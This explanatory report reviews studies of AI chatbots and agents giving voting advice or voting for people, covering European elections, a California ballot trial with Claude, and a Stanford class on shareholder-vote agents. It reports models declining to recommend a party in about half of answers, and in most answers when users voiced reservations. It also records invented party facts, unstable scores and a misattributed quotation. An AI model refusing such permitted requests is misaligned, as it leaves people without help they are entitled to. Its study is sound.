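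As Liberties' *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026), a preliminary report, describes, they gave each profile to the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini ten times with a request for voting advice, and another ten times with a request for the percentage match with each party. This made 200 conversations, all in clean sessions in Hungarian. The report gives detailed results for two of the profiles, those of Fidesz, the governing party, and Tisza, its main challenger. These are the counts for the ten requests for advice:

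| Chatbot and profile | Right party ranked closest | Tisza mentioned at all |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Fidesz profile | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| ChatGPT, Tisza profile | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Gemini, Fidesz profile | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Gemini, Tisza profile | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

With only ten runs per cell, a chatbot that put Tisza first a quarter of the time would still fail to do so in all ten runs about 6% of the time, so ChatGPT's true rate could be well above zero. GMX's *AI chatbots give 'inaccurate and unreliable' voting advice*, a news report on the full study, says ChatGPT failed to recommend Tisza in 90% of cases. Out of ten runs, that would differ from the preliminary report by one answer. Gemini's difference between the two profiles, 10 against 1, is far too large to be chance.

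ChatGPT named the Democratic Coalition (DK) as the closest match for the Tisza profile in half of its answers. Polls consistently showed that DK had no significant chance of winning the 5% of votes needed to enter parliament. A voter who followed this advice would probably have backed a party that won no seats, even though the party that shared all of their stated positions could win the election. The chatbots rarely mentioned such tactical considerations. In 96% of responses across the full study, they also discussed parties that weren't running, according to GMX.

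Asking for percentages gave no better results. ChatGPT never gave Tisza a score, although it scored Fidesz and DK in 90% of cases each. Gemini scored Tisza in 90% of cases, but it also scored Momentum every time, though that party wasn't on the ballot. Its percentages sometimes put nearly all the opposition parties at the same distance from the Fidesz profile, despite clear differences between them.

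The scores also changed between runs. For the same Fidesz profile, ChatGPT gave the Socialist party MSZP a match of 25–35% in one run and 60–70% in another. A person who asked only once would have no reason to suspect that the score could change.

Most answers didn't explicitly recommend a party, and some began by refusing to, but they still analyzed the parties in a way that favored some over others. Simon argues in *What Happens When AI Gives You Voting Advice?*, written for Liberties, that such refusals may make the advice more persuasive because they sound careful. The study didn't test this on users.

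### Party size and fame

A natural explanation for these results is that models favor parties that appear often in their training text. Atkinson and Saproza suggest this explanation for the AfD, whose rise has attracted much media and academic attention. It also fits the Dutch results, since forecasters expected PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA to win the most seats. The municipal test provides the best evidence, because local parties appear in relatively little of that text.

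But a party's current size explains little about which parties the chatbots prefer. In Hungary, Tisza won 53.2% of the vote and Fidesz 38.6% (Hungarian Helsinki Committee, 2026), but ChatGPT preferred a party that was struggling to reach 5%. The Japanese Communist Party is also tiny. In the Netherlands, the chatbots almost never put CDA first, although it was closing in on PVV in the polls, according to TRT World's *AI chatbots ‘unreliable and biased’ in election guidance, says Dutch watchdog*.

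The amount of text written about a party over the years is a more likely explanation than the party's size. Tisza rose to prominence only after 2024, whereas DK and Momentum had existed for much longer, so older training text would contain more about them. This would also explain why the chatbots kept mentioning parties that had dropped out of the race.

Even this version has exceptions. Dutch chatbots recommended the right-wing party JA21 surprisingly often, although it is fairly new and had received less coverage than its rivals. Models have also varied in how they treat Die Linke. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* cites earlier research in which ChatGPT 3.5 overestimated the party's support in the 2017 German election. That study asked the model to predict votes from facts that included party loyalty, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that models don't all neglect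 the same parties.

### What the models read and how they compare

Hall and Miyazaki propose a more specific cause for the Japanese results. The Communist Party publishes a daily newspaper, *Shimbun Akahata*, which looks much like an ordinary newspaper and is free to read online. Major national newspapers, by contrast, have blocked the programs that collect web pages for AI companies, and two of them, Asahi Shimbun and Nikkei, are suing the AI search company Perplexity. The party's website was among the most cited sources across all the models.

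The researchers also asked the models to sort 30 web addresses into news media and public relations. The models classified the major newspapers and television networks correctly every time, but often labeled the Communist Party's site as independent journalism. This mislabeling makes the explanation plausible but doesn't prove that the newspaper caused the recommendations. A direct test would be to run the same profiles with the party's site removed from the search results.

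Models can also misjudge where parties stand. Suppose a voter is at 9 on the German immigration scale, a center-right party is at 8 and a far-right party is at 11. The center-right party is the better match because it is 1 point away and the far-right party is 2. If a model wrongly places the center-right party at 6, that party is now 3 points away and the far-right party becomes the best match. An error like this about the Christian Democrats could produce many extra AfD recommendations even if the model had no bias toward the AfD. Atkinson and Saproza cite research showing that language models struggle to reproduce German parties' own Wahl-O-Mat answers.

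Gemini may instead have had the correct positions but compared them by something like a directional rule rather than by distance, though such a rule alone can't explain the results. On the same scale, whose midpoint is 6, a voter at 7 would get a directional score of 1 × 2 = 2 with the center-right party and 1 × 5 = 5 with the far-right one. This would explain the AfD's gains on the right. But the same rule should have helped Die Linke on the left, and Gemini moved those voters to the more moderate Social Democrats.

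Developers can deal with missing or one-sided sources by giving the model the parties' positions. Wahl.Chat, which Michel Schimpf and colleagues launched before the 2025 German election, answers voters' questions from party manifestos and tells them when a manifesto doesn't cover their question. Schimpf told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that a determined user could still push it toward biased answers. Hall suggests election commissions or nonpartisan organizations publish party positions in a standard format that every AI system can read, which would give a new party like Tisza the same space as an old one.

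If an adviser relies on parties' own statements, parties can write them to influence its advice. Hall expects campaigns to do this, much as they learned to write for search engines, and wants an adviser to check promises against candidates' records. That would be useful to voters, but it would depend more on the model's judgment than using a table of positions does, which leaves more room for hidden bias.

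### Random variation

The researchers in Germany ran all 6,022 voters through Gemini a second time, and it named the same party for 85% of them. This limits how much of its disagreement with the expert model could be random. For any voter, the chance that two runs agree is no higher than the chance that one run gives Gemini's most common answer. A single run therefore gives a different answer for at most about 15% of voters. Gemini disagreed with the expert model on 32%, so for at least about 17% of voters, its most common answer differed from the expert model's.

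Randomness doesn't explain the excess of AfD recommendations, because each party's overall share was practically identical in the two runs. Many individual voters did get a different answer the second time, as might happen to someone whose positions fall between two parties.

An adviser could reduce this variation by running the same profile several times and reporting how often each party came first. Someone who got the Christian Democrats six times and the AfD four times would at least know that the result was close. But repetition can't correct a consistent error. Over ten runs, ChatGPT's most common answer was DK when it should have been Tisza.

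### What a better profile could fix

A more detailed voter profile can only help if gaps in the existing profile caused the error. In Germany, Gemini and the expert model used the same six numbers, so missing information about the voters can't by itself explain why one recommended the AfD to 29% and the other to 19%. In Hungary, the chatbots failed even though the profiles contained every position that a voting advice application would have used. More detail about the voter wouldn't help a chatbot learn that Momentum isn't on the ballot. The chatbots also failed on Dutch profiles that exactly matched a neglected party.

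Japan is the clearest case for a better profile. If four parties agree on the issues in the profile, the chatbot needs the voter's view on something that divides them. It could ask about that, or ask directly how the voter feels about the Communist Party. Some people agree with the party on defense but would never vote for it, and adding more policy statements to the profile would not record this.

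Extra detail might also reduce the harm from a model's bias. Many of Gemini's additional AfD recommendations went to people close to the Christian Democrats on three broad issues. With ten more issues, including some on which the two parties sharply disagree, small errors about either party would matter less. A list of parties the voter refuses to support would be simpler, and would prevent the most unwelcome recommendations even if the model misplaced every party. But it could also exclude a party the voter has misunderstood, and these tools are meant partly to correct such misunderstandings.

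The German survey would need questions on wages and abortion before any method could match Ana well. Once an adviser has her answers, there is little reason to have a chatbot calculate the match. A chatbot could help her explain her views and priorities, and a published formula could then compare them with positions the parties have confirmed.

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, wants providers to stop their chatbots from giving voting advice. Liberties would allow personalized advice only from systems that meet high standards of accuracy and consistency. Repeating the Hungarian experiment with all five parties' Voksmonitor answers in the prompt could test whether the errors are fixable. If ChatGPT then matched the Tisza profile with Tisza, its main problem would be its information about the parties, which developers can correct. If it still chose DK, it would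 be failing to compare the answers correctly, which a short computer program can do every time.

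## Free text: one voter's self-description on a California ballot

In May 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander gave Claude a short paragraph about himself and asked for advice on each race in California's June primary (*Use AI This Election*, Astral Codex Ten). He called himself a "centrist liberal abundance YIMBY". YIMBYs ("yes in my backyard") want cities to allow more housing, and "abundance" liberals want government to make it easier to build things in general. He named Kelsey Piper, Matt Yglesias and Ezra Klein as favorite political writers. He also wrote that he was wary of government overreach but not a doctrinaire libertarian, and that he wanted to help people in ways that work.

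### From a favorite writer to a candidate

The paragraph didn't mention schools, so when Claude reached the race for state superintendent of public instruction, it inferred Alexander's views from those of Piper, who writes about education. Claude summarized "the Kelsey Piper view" as five positions: teach reading through phonics, keep standardized tests, allow alternatives to ordinary public schools, oppose teachers' unions when they block reform, and put evidence before loyalty to the public school system.

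Claude then reduced these positions to three criteria. The best candidate would have explicitly backed phonics, would be willing to push the school system instead of deferring to the California Teachers Association (the state's largest teachers' union), and would at least not be hostile to charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run. Claude applied the criteria to eight candidates.

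| Candidate | Claude's assessment |
|---|---|
| Al Muratsuchi | Clearest fit: co-authored a law that funded phonics-based teaching |
| Anthony Rendon | Second-strongest fit: ran an early-childhood program, but tightened charter regulation |
| Josh Newman | "Dark horse": similar outlook, but less identified with phonics |
| Gus Mattammal | Closest to Piper on school choice, but no political coalition |
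| Richard Barrera | One to skip: the teachers' union's candidate |
| Nichelle Henderson, Frank Lara | Further from Piper: candidates of the union-friendly left |
| Sonja Shaw | Ruled out: a conservative campaign against protections for transgender students |

Claude ranked the candidates largely on phonics and recommended Muratsuchi. Alexander voted for Newman, but Muratsuchi was his close second choice. He still thought Claude's answer was better than any voter guide he had seen.

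Claude assumed that Alexander agrees with Piper about schools, although people can admire a writer and disagree with some of her views. It also attributed to Piper the phrase "a crime against humanity" for California's failure to adopt phonics reforms, but a reader who checked couldn't find her saying it. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander suggested that Claude had taken the phrase from another blogger, who used it just before quoting her. The misquotation probably didn't affect the recommendation. But when a profile describes a person through a writer they admire, a mistake about the writer can lead the adviser to misjudge the person.

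Claude's information about the candidates may have mattered more. In the official statements in the California Secretary of State's *Superintendent of Public Instruction* (2026), Muratsuchi mentions phonics and the science of reading, but Newman mentions neither. However, in a questionnaire from the San Francisco political group GrowSF, published as *Josh Newman* (2026), Newman listed evidence-based teaching and early intervention as his first priority, including wider screening for struggling readers. A reader also found a page about the literacy crisis on Newman's campaign site. With this information, Claude might have ranked Newman higher even if Alexander's profile had stayed the same.

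GrowSF, a group that favors more housing and has politics fairly close to Alexander's, endorsed his candidate, Newman, for a reason that Claude's criteria didn't cover. Newman was the only candidate willing to say that the superintendent should be appointed instead of elected, according to GrowSF's *California State Superintendent of Public Instruction* (2026). Barrera was harder to classify than Claude's answer suggested, because the state's charter schools association endorsed him four months after the teachers' union did, CalMatters (2026) reports. That endorsement may have come too late for Claude to take into account.

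Claude also favored Muratsuchi because he seemed reasonably likely to reach the November runoff. Shaw and Barrera advanced instead, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Shaw and Barrera advance to run-off for state schools superintendent* (2026). Wendy Castaneda Leal, whom Claude hadn't listed, finished third. Barrera later won the office, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Richard Barrera wins state superintendent race as Sonja Shaw concedes* (2026). One wrong forecast is weak evidence, but Alexander hadn't told Claude how much weight to give a candidate's chances.

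### Ten grades

Alexander graded Claude on ten races in which he had been unsure how to vote. He gave an A if Claude recommended the candidate he eventually voted for, a B for his second choice in a large field, a C for a choice he understood but disagreed with, and an F for someone he hated. Claude received five As, three Bs and two Cs.

These grades probably overstate how well Claude predicted his choices, because he read its advice before voting. In the superintendent race, he said the advice was crucial in deciding what to research further. If he would have chosen Claude's candidate in three of the ten races anyway, and its advice persuaded him in two more, he would have given the same five As.

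Some of this influence may be desirable, since people should sometimes change their minds when they learn something new about a candidate. But we can't tell from the grades whether Alexander learned something or deferred to Claude. He could test this better by researching some races without Claude, recording his choices, and only then reading its advice.

This was also one person's informal, uncontrolled trial. Even if the ten races were a random sample, five As would be consistent with a true agreement rate anywhere from about 20% to 80%. Alexander says that if he were short of time, he would trust Claude over newspaper endorsements or a party-line vote, but he didn't grade those methods on the same races, so the five As have no baseline.

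As a rough comparison, Alexander ended by asking Claude to ignore his beliefs and say whom it would recommend if it knew nothing about him. Claude changed four recommendations, and Alexander preferred three of the new ones to the originals. His profile may have made the advice worse in those three races. However, it was still in the conversation, and Alexander suspects that Claude treated the request as a chance to make more "emotional" judgments. Asking in a new conversation, without the profile, would be a fairer comparison.

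### What Claude read into the paragraph

Alexander thinks most of the disagreements came from something he hadn't told Claude. In important races he tries to make his vote count, but in races that don't matter he is willing to make a utopian or amusing choice. Claude tended to ignore candidates with no chance of winning.

This is easy to fix in a free-text profile. One reader built a profile by having Claude ask questions first, and included a rule to vote "expressively" when a race was unlikely to be close and strategically when the vote might be decisive. Claude applied the rule to the governor's race, recommending Matt Mahan as the best match on the merits and naming Katie Porter as the safer choice if the reader wanted to vote strategically. An issue-position vector has no place for such a rule unless its designers add one.

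Other disagreements came from what Alexander had written. "Abundance YIMBY" was the main policy commitment in his paragraph, and Claude treated him almost as a single-issue voter. He is considering putting the phrase after the names of his favorite writers next time. That might help if the model gives more weight to whatever comes first, but he hasn't tested this. It could also make Claude rely even more on the writers, which it already relied on in the superintendent race.

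He also thinks Claude inferred from the word "liberal" that he leans Democratic. He does, but Claude then avoided Republican candidates more than he wanted. In future he might tell it to cross party lines when there is a convincing enough reason.

The paragraph was more useful on Measure A, a proposal to renew a community college district's property tax of $48 a year per parcel. Alexander's wish to help people was a reason to support low-cost college places and job training, but he was also wary of government, which was a reason to look closely at the district's history of serious mismanagement. Claude leaned weakly toward yes, partly because the district had improved, but said that voting no would be reasonable for someone who thinks underperforming institutions should face budget discipline.

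With that last piece of advice, Claude told Alexander which belief would change the recommendation. A score of +1 for college funding would not have given Claude both sides of his view. But Alexander had said only that he was wary, not how wary, so Claude still had to decide how much that should count.

### The same candidate for a socialist

Another reader reused Alexander's prompt but described themselves very differently, as a "developmentalist market socialist" whose favorite writers were John Ganz and Matt Bruenig. Claude again recommended Muratsuchi. This time its reasons included his $10 billion bond for school buildings and his endorsement by the California Federation of Teachers, which is the smaller of the two main teachers' unions and which Claude described as the more militant. In its answer to Alexander, Claude had treated the same endorsement as a sign that Muratsuchi was somewhat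 independent of the dominant union.

Both recommendations may be right, because two people can prefer the same candidate for different reasons. But an explanation in the voter's own terms is weak evidence that the profile determined the choice. One way to check is to remove a phrase from the profile, ask again in a new conversation, and see whether the recommendation changes.

A few readers left out the paragraph and asked chatbots to guess Alexander's vote from who he is and what he has written. One chatbot guessed Newman first and Muratsuchi second, matching Alexander's ranking. Another would guess only his choice for governor, and named Matt Mahan. A large body of writing could well make a better profile than a paragraph, but the chatbot that guessed Newman may have found the vote he had already published.

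### Written principles for shareholder votes

Andrew Hall, the Stanford political scientist who co-ran the Japanese experiment, tested a free-text profile of an organization, ISS, one of the two dominant firms that advise investors on how to vote on shareholder proposals. Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate* describes how Hall wrote a prompt setting out ISS's principles: board accountability, shareholder rights, executive pay that follows performance, and openness about environmental and social risks. He then gave a Claude model 35 real proposals from recent years. With the right prompt, its answers matched ISS's recommendations on over 90% of them.

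The model's advice could have influenced Alexander's votes but not ISS's positions. But ISS is probably easier to represent than a person, because it applies written guidelines to proposals that often resemble earlier ones. Those guidelines may also have been in the model's training data. One of its answers mentioned "ISS guidelines", so ISS's name may have supplied information that wasn't in Hall's prompt, much as Piper's name did in Alexander's case.

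Hall doesn't report testing the successful prompt on new proposals, or how many of the 35 proposals ISS supported. If ISS had opposed 28, always answering no would have agreed with it 80% of the time. Getting 32 right would then close (0.914 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80), or about 57%, of the gap between that baseline and perfect agreement. This would still be a good result, but less impressive than the 90% figure suggests.

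The agreement rate shifted noticeably when Hall made small changes to the instructions, such as emphasizing "long-term shareholder value" or "stakeholder accountability". Both phrases could fit the principles in his prompt. But if a proposal asked a retailer to report on injuries in its warehouses, a model given the first phrase might evaluate whether the report would benefit investors, while one given the second might evaluate whether workers deserve the information.

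Hall also worked with Claude on a profile of his views about corporate governance. It included a preference for transparency, skepticism of concentrated power, and a dislike of proposals that put ideology ahead of evidence. He tested it on a proposal that Microsoft report on human rights risks in its AI systems. Transparency was a reason to support the proposal, but the model recommended voting no because it classified the "human rights" framing as ideological. Hall agreed with the recommendation and the reasoning. His written principles didn't settle which concern should take priority, so a different model could have reached the opposite answer from the same text.

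Hall wants AI companies to warn users when a small change in a proposal's wording would reverse the recommendation. A similar warning about the wording of the user's profile would be useful. An adviser could reword the profile several ways, keeping its meaning as close as possible, and tell the user if the recommendation changed.

### One-sentence profiles

Jan Zilinsky of the Technical University of Munich gave 12 language models six one-sentence profiles and asked whether the person should vote for a Democrat or a Republican. Each model answered each question ten times with the Democrat mentioned first and ten times with the Republican first, for 1,440 answers. The AI Voting Advice Project's *LLM Voting Advice for Politically Aligned Users* reports that the models declined to recommend a party in 51.4% of those answers.

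| Self-description | Declined: Democratic side | Declined: Republican side |
|---|---|---|
| "Socially and economically" liberal or conservative | 5.8% | 11.2% |
| Typically, but not always, agrees with the party | 56.2% | 63.7% |
| Agrees with the party on the issues but dislikes its methods | 87.5% | 83.8% |

All 700 recommendations matched the person's stated side, so the order of the parties in the question never led a model to recommend the opposite party. The order could still have affected how often models declined. Refusal rates differed greatly between models, at 6.7% for Grok 4.1 Fast and 91.7% for Gemini 3 Flash.

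People who added a reservation got less help, even though they had revealed more about their politics than someone who only used a label. The answer format probably contributed, because Zilinsky allowed only "Democrat", "Republican" or a refusal, so a model couldn't recommend a party and then discuss the person's objection to its methods. The profiles with reservations also named a party, which the plain labels didn't, so a cleaner test would add the reservation to an otherwise identical sentence.

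More ambiguous descriptions produced a partisan lean. *Measuring Partisan Bias and Issue Ownership in AI Models* (Zilinsky, 2026) also tested descriptions of people who could support either party, such as someone "economically conservative, but socially liberal". The models recommended Democrats in 42% of these cases and Republicans in 34%. For people who disliked or disagreed with both parties, the figures were 27.9% and 15.1%. The descriptions gave the models no good basis for choosing a party, so the choice depended heavily on the model. Models from xAI and DeepSeek tended to recommend Republicans.

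### How much is "first"?

In her paragraph, Ana put wages first and said she wanted less immigration because employers use it to hold down pay. An adviser could infer that she cares about immigration mainly because of its effect on wages. A candidate who would cut immigration but lower the minimum wage might therefore appeal to her less than her +2 on immigration suggests.

But the paragraph doesn't say how far ahead wages are. Suppose an adviser converts the paragraph's three views, on wages, immigration and the carbon tax, into Ana's earlier scores, uses city-block distance, and gives immigration and the carbon tax a weight of 1. These are her distances from the three made-up parties:

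| Weight on wages | Party A | Party B | Party C | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 6 | 6 | 5.5 | C |
| 2 | 6 | 9 | 7 | A |

Both weights are reasonable readings of "wages come first", and the best match changes at a weight of 1.5. If the adviser also knew her views on housing, abortion and the police, each with a weight of 1, Party A would be the best match at any weight on wages above 1. Asking Ana about the issues she forgot to mention would therefore be more useful than asking exactly how much wages matter to her.

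## Interviews: students train AI agents to vote for them

An interviewer can notice that Ana never mentioned abortion and ask her about it. In a 2026 class at Stanford's business school, thirty undergraduates had AI agents interview them and then vote on their behalf on shareholder proposals, the motions that investors submit for a company's annual meeting. Andrew Hall taught the class with Piper Fleming and Madeleine Mayhew, and they describe it in *Training AI to Govern for Us*.

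Unlike Scott Alexander, the students recorded their own votes before an AI could influence them, voting yes or no on ten real proposals in the week before the session. The instructors said only that they were collecting preferences, so students had no reason to coach their agents on those proposals.

In class, each student discussed their voting philosophy with Claude. Fleming's software saved the answers in a structured text file, then put the whole file into the instructions for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. The model then voted on the same ten proposals as the student. Nobody adjusted the model to fit individual students, so the file was the agent's only information about its student. On average, agents matched their students on 62% of the votes, and two matched on all ten.

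### Five ways to teach an agent

Hall expected students to read proposals and give simple yes-or-no answers, but many redesigned the interview. One student opened with a paragraph on labor, gender and inequality, then answered about twenty questions. She noticed that Claude kept returning to topics her paragraph had already covered, so she asked it for ten quick questions that would be really hard for her. Claude moved on to gun control and health care, on which she hadn't yet given her views. Her agent got all ten votes right.

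The other student with a perfect score trained his agent through debate. He answered only a handful of questions, then told Claude to ask about his values more broadly and challenge his replies. Claude periodically summarized what it had learned, and he reacted to the summary. A debate like this can show which principle someone keeps when two conflict, which Hall's own written profile had left open. It can also change the person's mind, and an agent that learned the new view would then have lost points because it was scored against votes cast a week earlier.

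Another student answered just five questions but wrote a set of rules for each, with his reasoning, the evidence the agent should consult, the exceptions, and the cases where the rule shouldn't apply. His rule on emissions also covered pollution and deforestation, but not the broader category of "ESG" (environmental, social and governance) proposals, which he wanted the agent to treat separately. Rules like these can include conditions that a single number leaves out, but they don't help the agent much with proposals they don't cover.

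One student let Claude choose all the questions. After ten, he stopped and asked what it had assumed about him and how it would vote on issues they hadn't discussed. Claude inferred that he wanted companies to be transparent but didn't want to restrict them. He had never said this, but he thought it was exactly right. This is close to AI Frontiers' proposal that an adviser show people its guesses and let them correct mistakes.

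The last method used almost no questions. A student had Claude write a "constitution" for her, several paragraphs long, based on the newsletters she followed. This saves effort, but it has the same weakness as inferring Alexander's views on schools from Kelsey Piper's.

The instructors don't report scores for the agents trained with rules, stated assumptions or newsletters. *GUIDE* (2026) describes a system that combines techniques like these. It uses pairwise choices, rules and free text, and picks each question partly by how informative the answer is likely to be.

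### What a 62% match is worth

The instructors compare the agents' 62% accuracy with the 50% expected from random voting. That baseline is too low if most students voted the same way. For the next session, the instructors picked the three proposals that had divided the class most, so opinion was presumably more lopsided on the other seven. If the larger side averaged 19 students out of 30, always voting with the majority would be 63% accurate without any interviews, so the interviews would not have improved accuracy.

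A second useful baseline is to give the agent somebody else's profile. *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) did this with American and British answers to the World Values Survey, which covers religion, politics, economics and other topics. It used about 130 of each person's answers to predict other answers that the model hadn't seen. One method was a statistical model trained on thousands of respondents. Another put the answers into the prompt of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model much smaller and older than today's best. "Contested" questions are those that divided people more evenly.

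| Method and profile | All questions | Contested questions |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical model, own answers | 78.9% | 71.1% |
| Statistical model, someone else's answers | 70.2% | 55.1% |
| Llama, own answers | 62.3% | 55.2% |
| Llama, someone else's answers | 60.4% | 50.6% |

With no information about the individual, the statistical model got 72.7% right, or 58.7% on contested questions. So a respectable score can come almost entirely from what people have in common. Less than two points of Llama's 62.3%, which is similar to the class's result, depended on having the right person's profile. The statistical model's higher scores show that the answers contained much more information about the person than Llama used.

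Claude Haiku 4.5 may well use a profile better than Llama does. The class could test this by rerunning each agent with another student's file. If the match stayed near 62%, the agents weren't representing individual students.

*AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) reports a higher figure from spoken interviews conducted by an AI. A language model predicted the interviewees' support for several policies and matched their initial positions 82% of the time on average. That figure, too, should be compared with the accuracy of always predicting the majority's view.

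### Two perfect scores

A coin has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching ten votes. If p is that chance and n is the number of agents, the chance of at least two perfect scores is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

With 30 agents this is about 1 in 2,500. *Training AI to Govern for Us* gives "something like" 1 in 4,600, which would be correct for 22 agents. Perhaps only 22 students had an agent in the test, or perhaps the figure is wrong.

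The average agent did better than a coin flip, so a better comparison is a class in which all 30 agents have a 62% chance of getting each vote right. At least two agents would get perfect scores in about one in 40 such classes. That is unusual enough to suggest that some agents matched their students better than others did, but it doesn't show that the interview method was the reason.

Alternatively, Claude may have voted much the same way for everyone, and two students happened to share its views. Other systems have produced this kind of uniformity. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) studies a public website where AI agents interview people and then write opinions for them. In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions agents wrote from stored memory began with the same phrase. Opinions varied more when the agent had first interviewed its user on the topic, but longer stored profiles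 didn't make them more distinctive. These results favor asking people about the decision at hand, although only 33 opinions came from such interviews, and a distinctive opinion can still misstate the user's view.

The students also chose their own methods. Someone who asks for hard questions or enjoys a debate may have clearer views to begin with, which would make them easier for any agent to represent. The instructors describe only five of the thirty sessions, so other students might have used the same methods and ended up with poor agents. The test was also only ten votes long, so an agent that is right 80% of the time would get a perfect score about one time in nine.

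The instructors say they need repeated tests, which would be much more informative if they assigned the methods at random. With ten votes per student, reliably detecting an improvement from 62% to 72% would take at least 35 students per method. I expect the hard questions to help, if only because they stop the agent from asking for information it already has. Xu and colleagues' system provides some evidence for this. It picks the questions likely to be most informative, and needed only about eight of 131 to get 94% of the benefit of a full profile. But it used thousands of other people's answers to calculate which questions to ask, whereas Claude had to guess.

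Students' own impressions of their agents can't replace such a test. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, had 12 people in Britain help build agents to represent them on household energy. They corrected a written description of themselves, tried the agent on a few scenarios, and had it revised when it got them wrong. Ten of the 12 strongly agreed that their agent represented them well. But on new scenarios, the agents' answers matched the participants' with mixed success, and did best where most people gave similar answers anyway. The agents also never chose "neither", which people sometimes did.

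In one of Fell's cases, a correction went too far. A participant opposed cheaper energy tariffs for poorer households, but the agent agreed with him only after the description included this view explicitly. When a later scenario included such a tariff, the agent opposed it, but the participant was neutral. A student who writes rules for an agent runs the same risk unless they also write equally good exceptions.

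### Voting for a fund's investors

People who own shares through a mutual fund usually leave the voting to the fund's manager. When the fund company Vanguard let some of them choose a voting policy, only 2% of those eligible signed up. In *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025) suggest giving each investor an AI representative that would learn from their answers to multiple-choice and open-ended questions. They expect these questions to help, partly because long interviews with 1,000 people improved predictions of survey answers. Investors would see how the representative voted and why, and could correct it.

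The representative would estimate the probability that its investor supports a proposal. A developer could put the investor's preferences in the prompt, as the Stanford class did, or fine-tune a model on them. Fine-tuning might be more accurate but generalize badly to topics outside the training data. The fund would then weight each probability by the investor's share of the fund:

Support = v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vₙPₙ

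Suppose three investors own 60%, 30% and 10% of a fund, and their chances of supporting a proposal are 55%, 10% and 20%. The formula gives 38% support. If the fund first rounds each chance to a yes or a no, support rises to 60%, because the largest investor's 55% chance counts as a full yes. Fulay and colleagues allow either method, so a fund would need to choose one before the vote.

They ran no experiment and report no accuracy figure, leaving a comparison with investors' real votes to future work. The class is a small test of the version that uses prompts. If agents are right 62% of the time for supporters and opponents alike, a proposal with 70% support would appear to have 0.70 × 0.62 + 0.30 × 0.38, or about 55%. It would keep its majority, but its lead would shrink from 40 points to about 10. Errors that lean one way are worse. In one of Fell's scenarios, about slowing the charging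 of electric cars, whenever an agent and its person disagreed, the agent was in favor and the person was against.

### Trading votes

A probability of support measures how sure the model is, not how much the investor cares. The Stanford class ran into this problem a week later, when the instructors put the agents in a simulated legislature. The agents voted on the three most divisive proposals, and each had 100 tokens to spend. They could make public statements and pay one another to change their votes. Students could watch their agent's reasoning but couldn't overrule it, and the software enforced every deal.

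One agent sold its vote on the proposal its student cared about least, then spent the tokens on the other two. The student said he would have wanted this, though the instructors concede that it may have been a fluke. Another student's agent switched sides on the proposal she cared about most, without a clear reason. She suspected that she hadn't given it enough personality to defend her position under pressure. A third agent voted against all of its student's preferences. Many agents paid others that were already voting their way.

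The instructors concluded that almost none of the agents knew what their students would fight for, what they would trade away, or where they would refuse to compromise. That could explain why one agent gave up its student's top priority. It doesn't explain why agents paid their own supporters, which looks more like a failure to understand majority voting. The tokens were also worth nothing outside the game, so the agents had little reason to spend them carefully.

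Vote trading depends on how strongly a person holds each preference. *Revealing the Anatomy of Vote Trading* (2016) points out that legislators have one vote per decision, so they can show how much they care about a bill only by giving up a vote on another. Suppose another agent offers to support a higher minimum wage if Ana's agent votes against cutting immigration, and these votes would decide both issues. If winning on wages is worth 10 to Ana and winning on immigration is worth 4, she gains 6 from this deal and would lose 6 from the reverse. Her issue-position vector has +2 for both, so an agent that read only the vector would value either deal at zero.

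This isn't hard to ask about. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* experiment, Claude agents traded employees' belongings after Claude had asked each participant for their prices and preferred negotiating style. The agents made 186 deals for 69 people, who were generally satisfied. Political proposals don't have prices, but an interviewer could ask Ana to divide 100 points among them and to name any vote she would never trade away.

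How an agent negotiates also affects the outcome. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) simulated almost 6,000 discussions in which agents divided a budget among four priorities. The final budget was closer to a person's own preference when their agent wrote longer messages, was less cooperative, or gave its preferences as numbers. Exaggerating the numbers worked less well than stating them honestly.

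They also had agents represent 746 real people. Participants generally thought their agent expressed their opinions accurately, but one wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled." So two people with equally accurate profiles could have unequal influence if one told their agent to be polite.

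## The same people encoded in different ways

The Stanford students chose how to train their agents, so a good score could have come from the method or from the student. A cleaner test is to describe the same person to the same model in several ways, ask the same questions each time, and compare the predictions with the person's real answers. Several teams have run such tests, mostly with survey questions instead of votes.

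### Background facts, a summary and past answers

In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used the LISS panel, which repeatedly surveys the same Dutch households on subjects such as health, work, religion and politics. They built profiles from information collected before 2023 to predict the same people's later answers, with 500 respondents for each of two tasks.

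In one task, the model had to predict answers to the panel's "core" questions, which it asks again and again. The simplest profile contained 34 background facts, such as age, income bracket and household composition. The next added a written summary of the person's answers to earlier one-off surveys. The two richest profiles also included some of those answers in their original form, which a search program picked for each batch of questions by matching either words or meaning. These are the shares of answers that each model predicted exactly:

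| What the model read | GPT 5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 47.8% | not tested | not tested |
| Background facts | 50.7% | 51.5% | 48.6% |
| Facts and summary | 52.1% | 52.8% | 49.7% |
| Facts, summary and answers matched by words | 52.9% | 53.6% | 51.0% |
| Facts, summary and answers matched by meaning | 53.1% | 53.4% | 51.0% |

The margins of error are about 0.2 points, so the gains are real, but they are small. GPT 5.4 made only about a tenth fewer errors with the richest profile than with no profile, and more than half of that improvement came from the background facts.

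The design may understate how useful stored answers can be, because the panel asks the core questions repeatedly but the profiles for this task didn't include people's earlier answers to them. Lauderdale and colleagues found that a person's earlier answer to the same question is a strong guide. So if Ana gave her view on immigration last year, an adviser should look that up before inferring it from her answers on other subjects.

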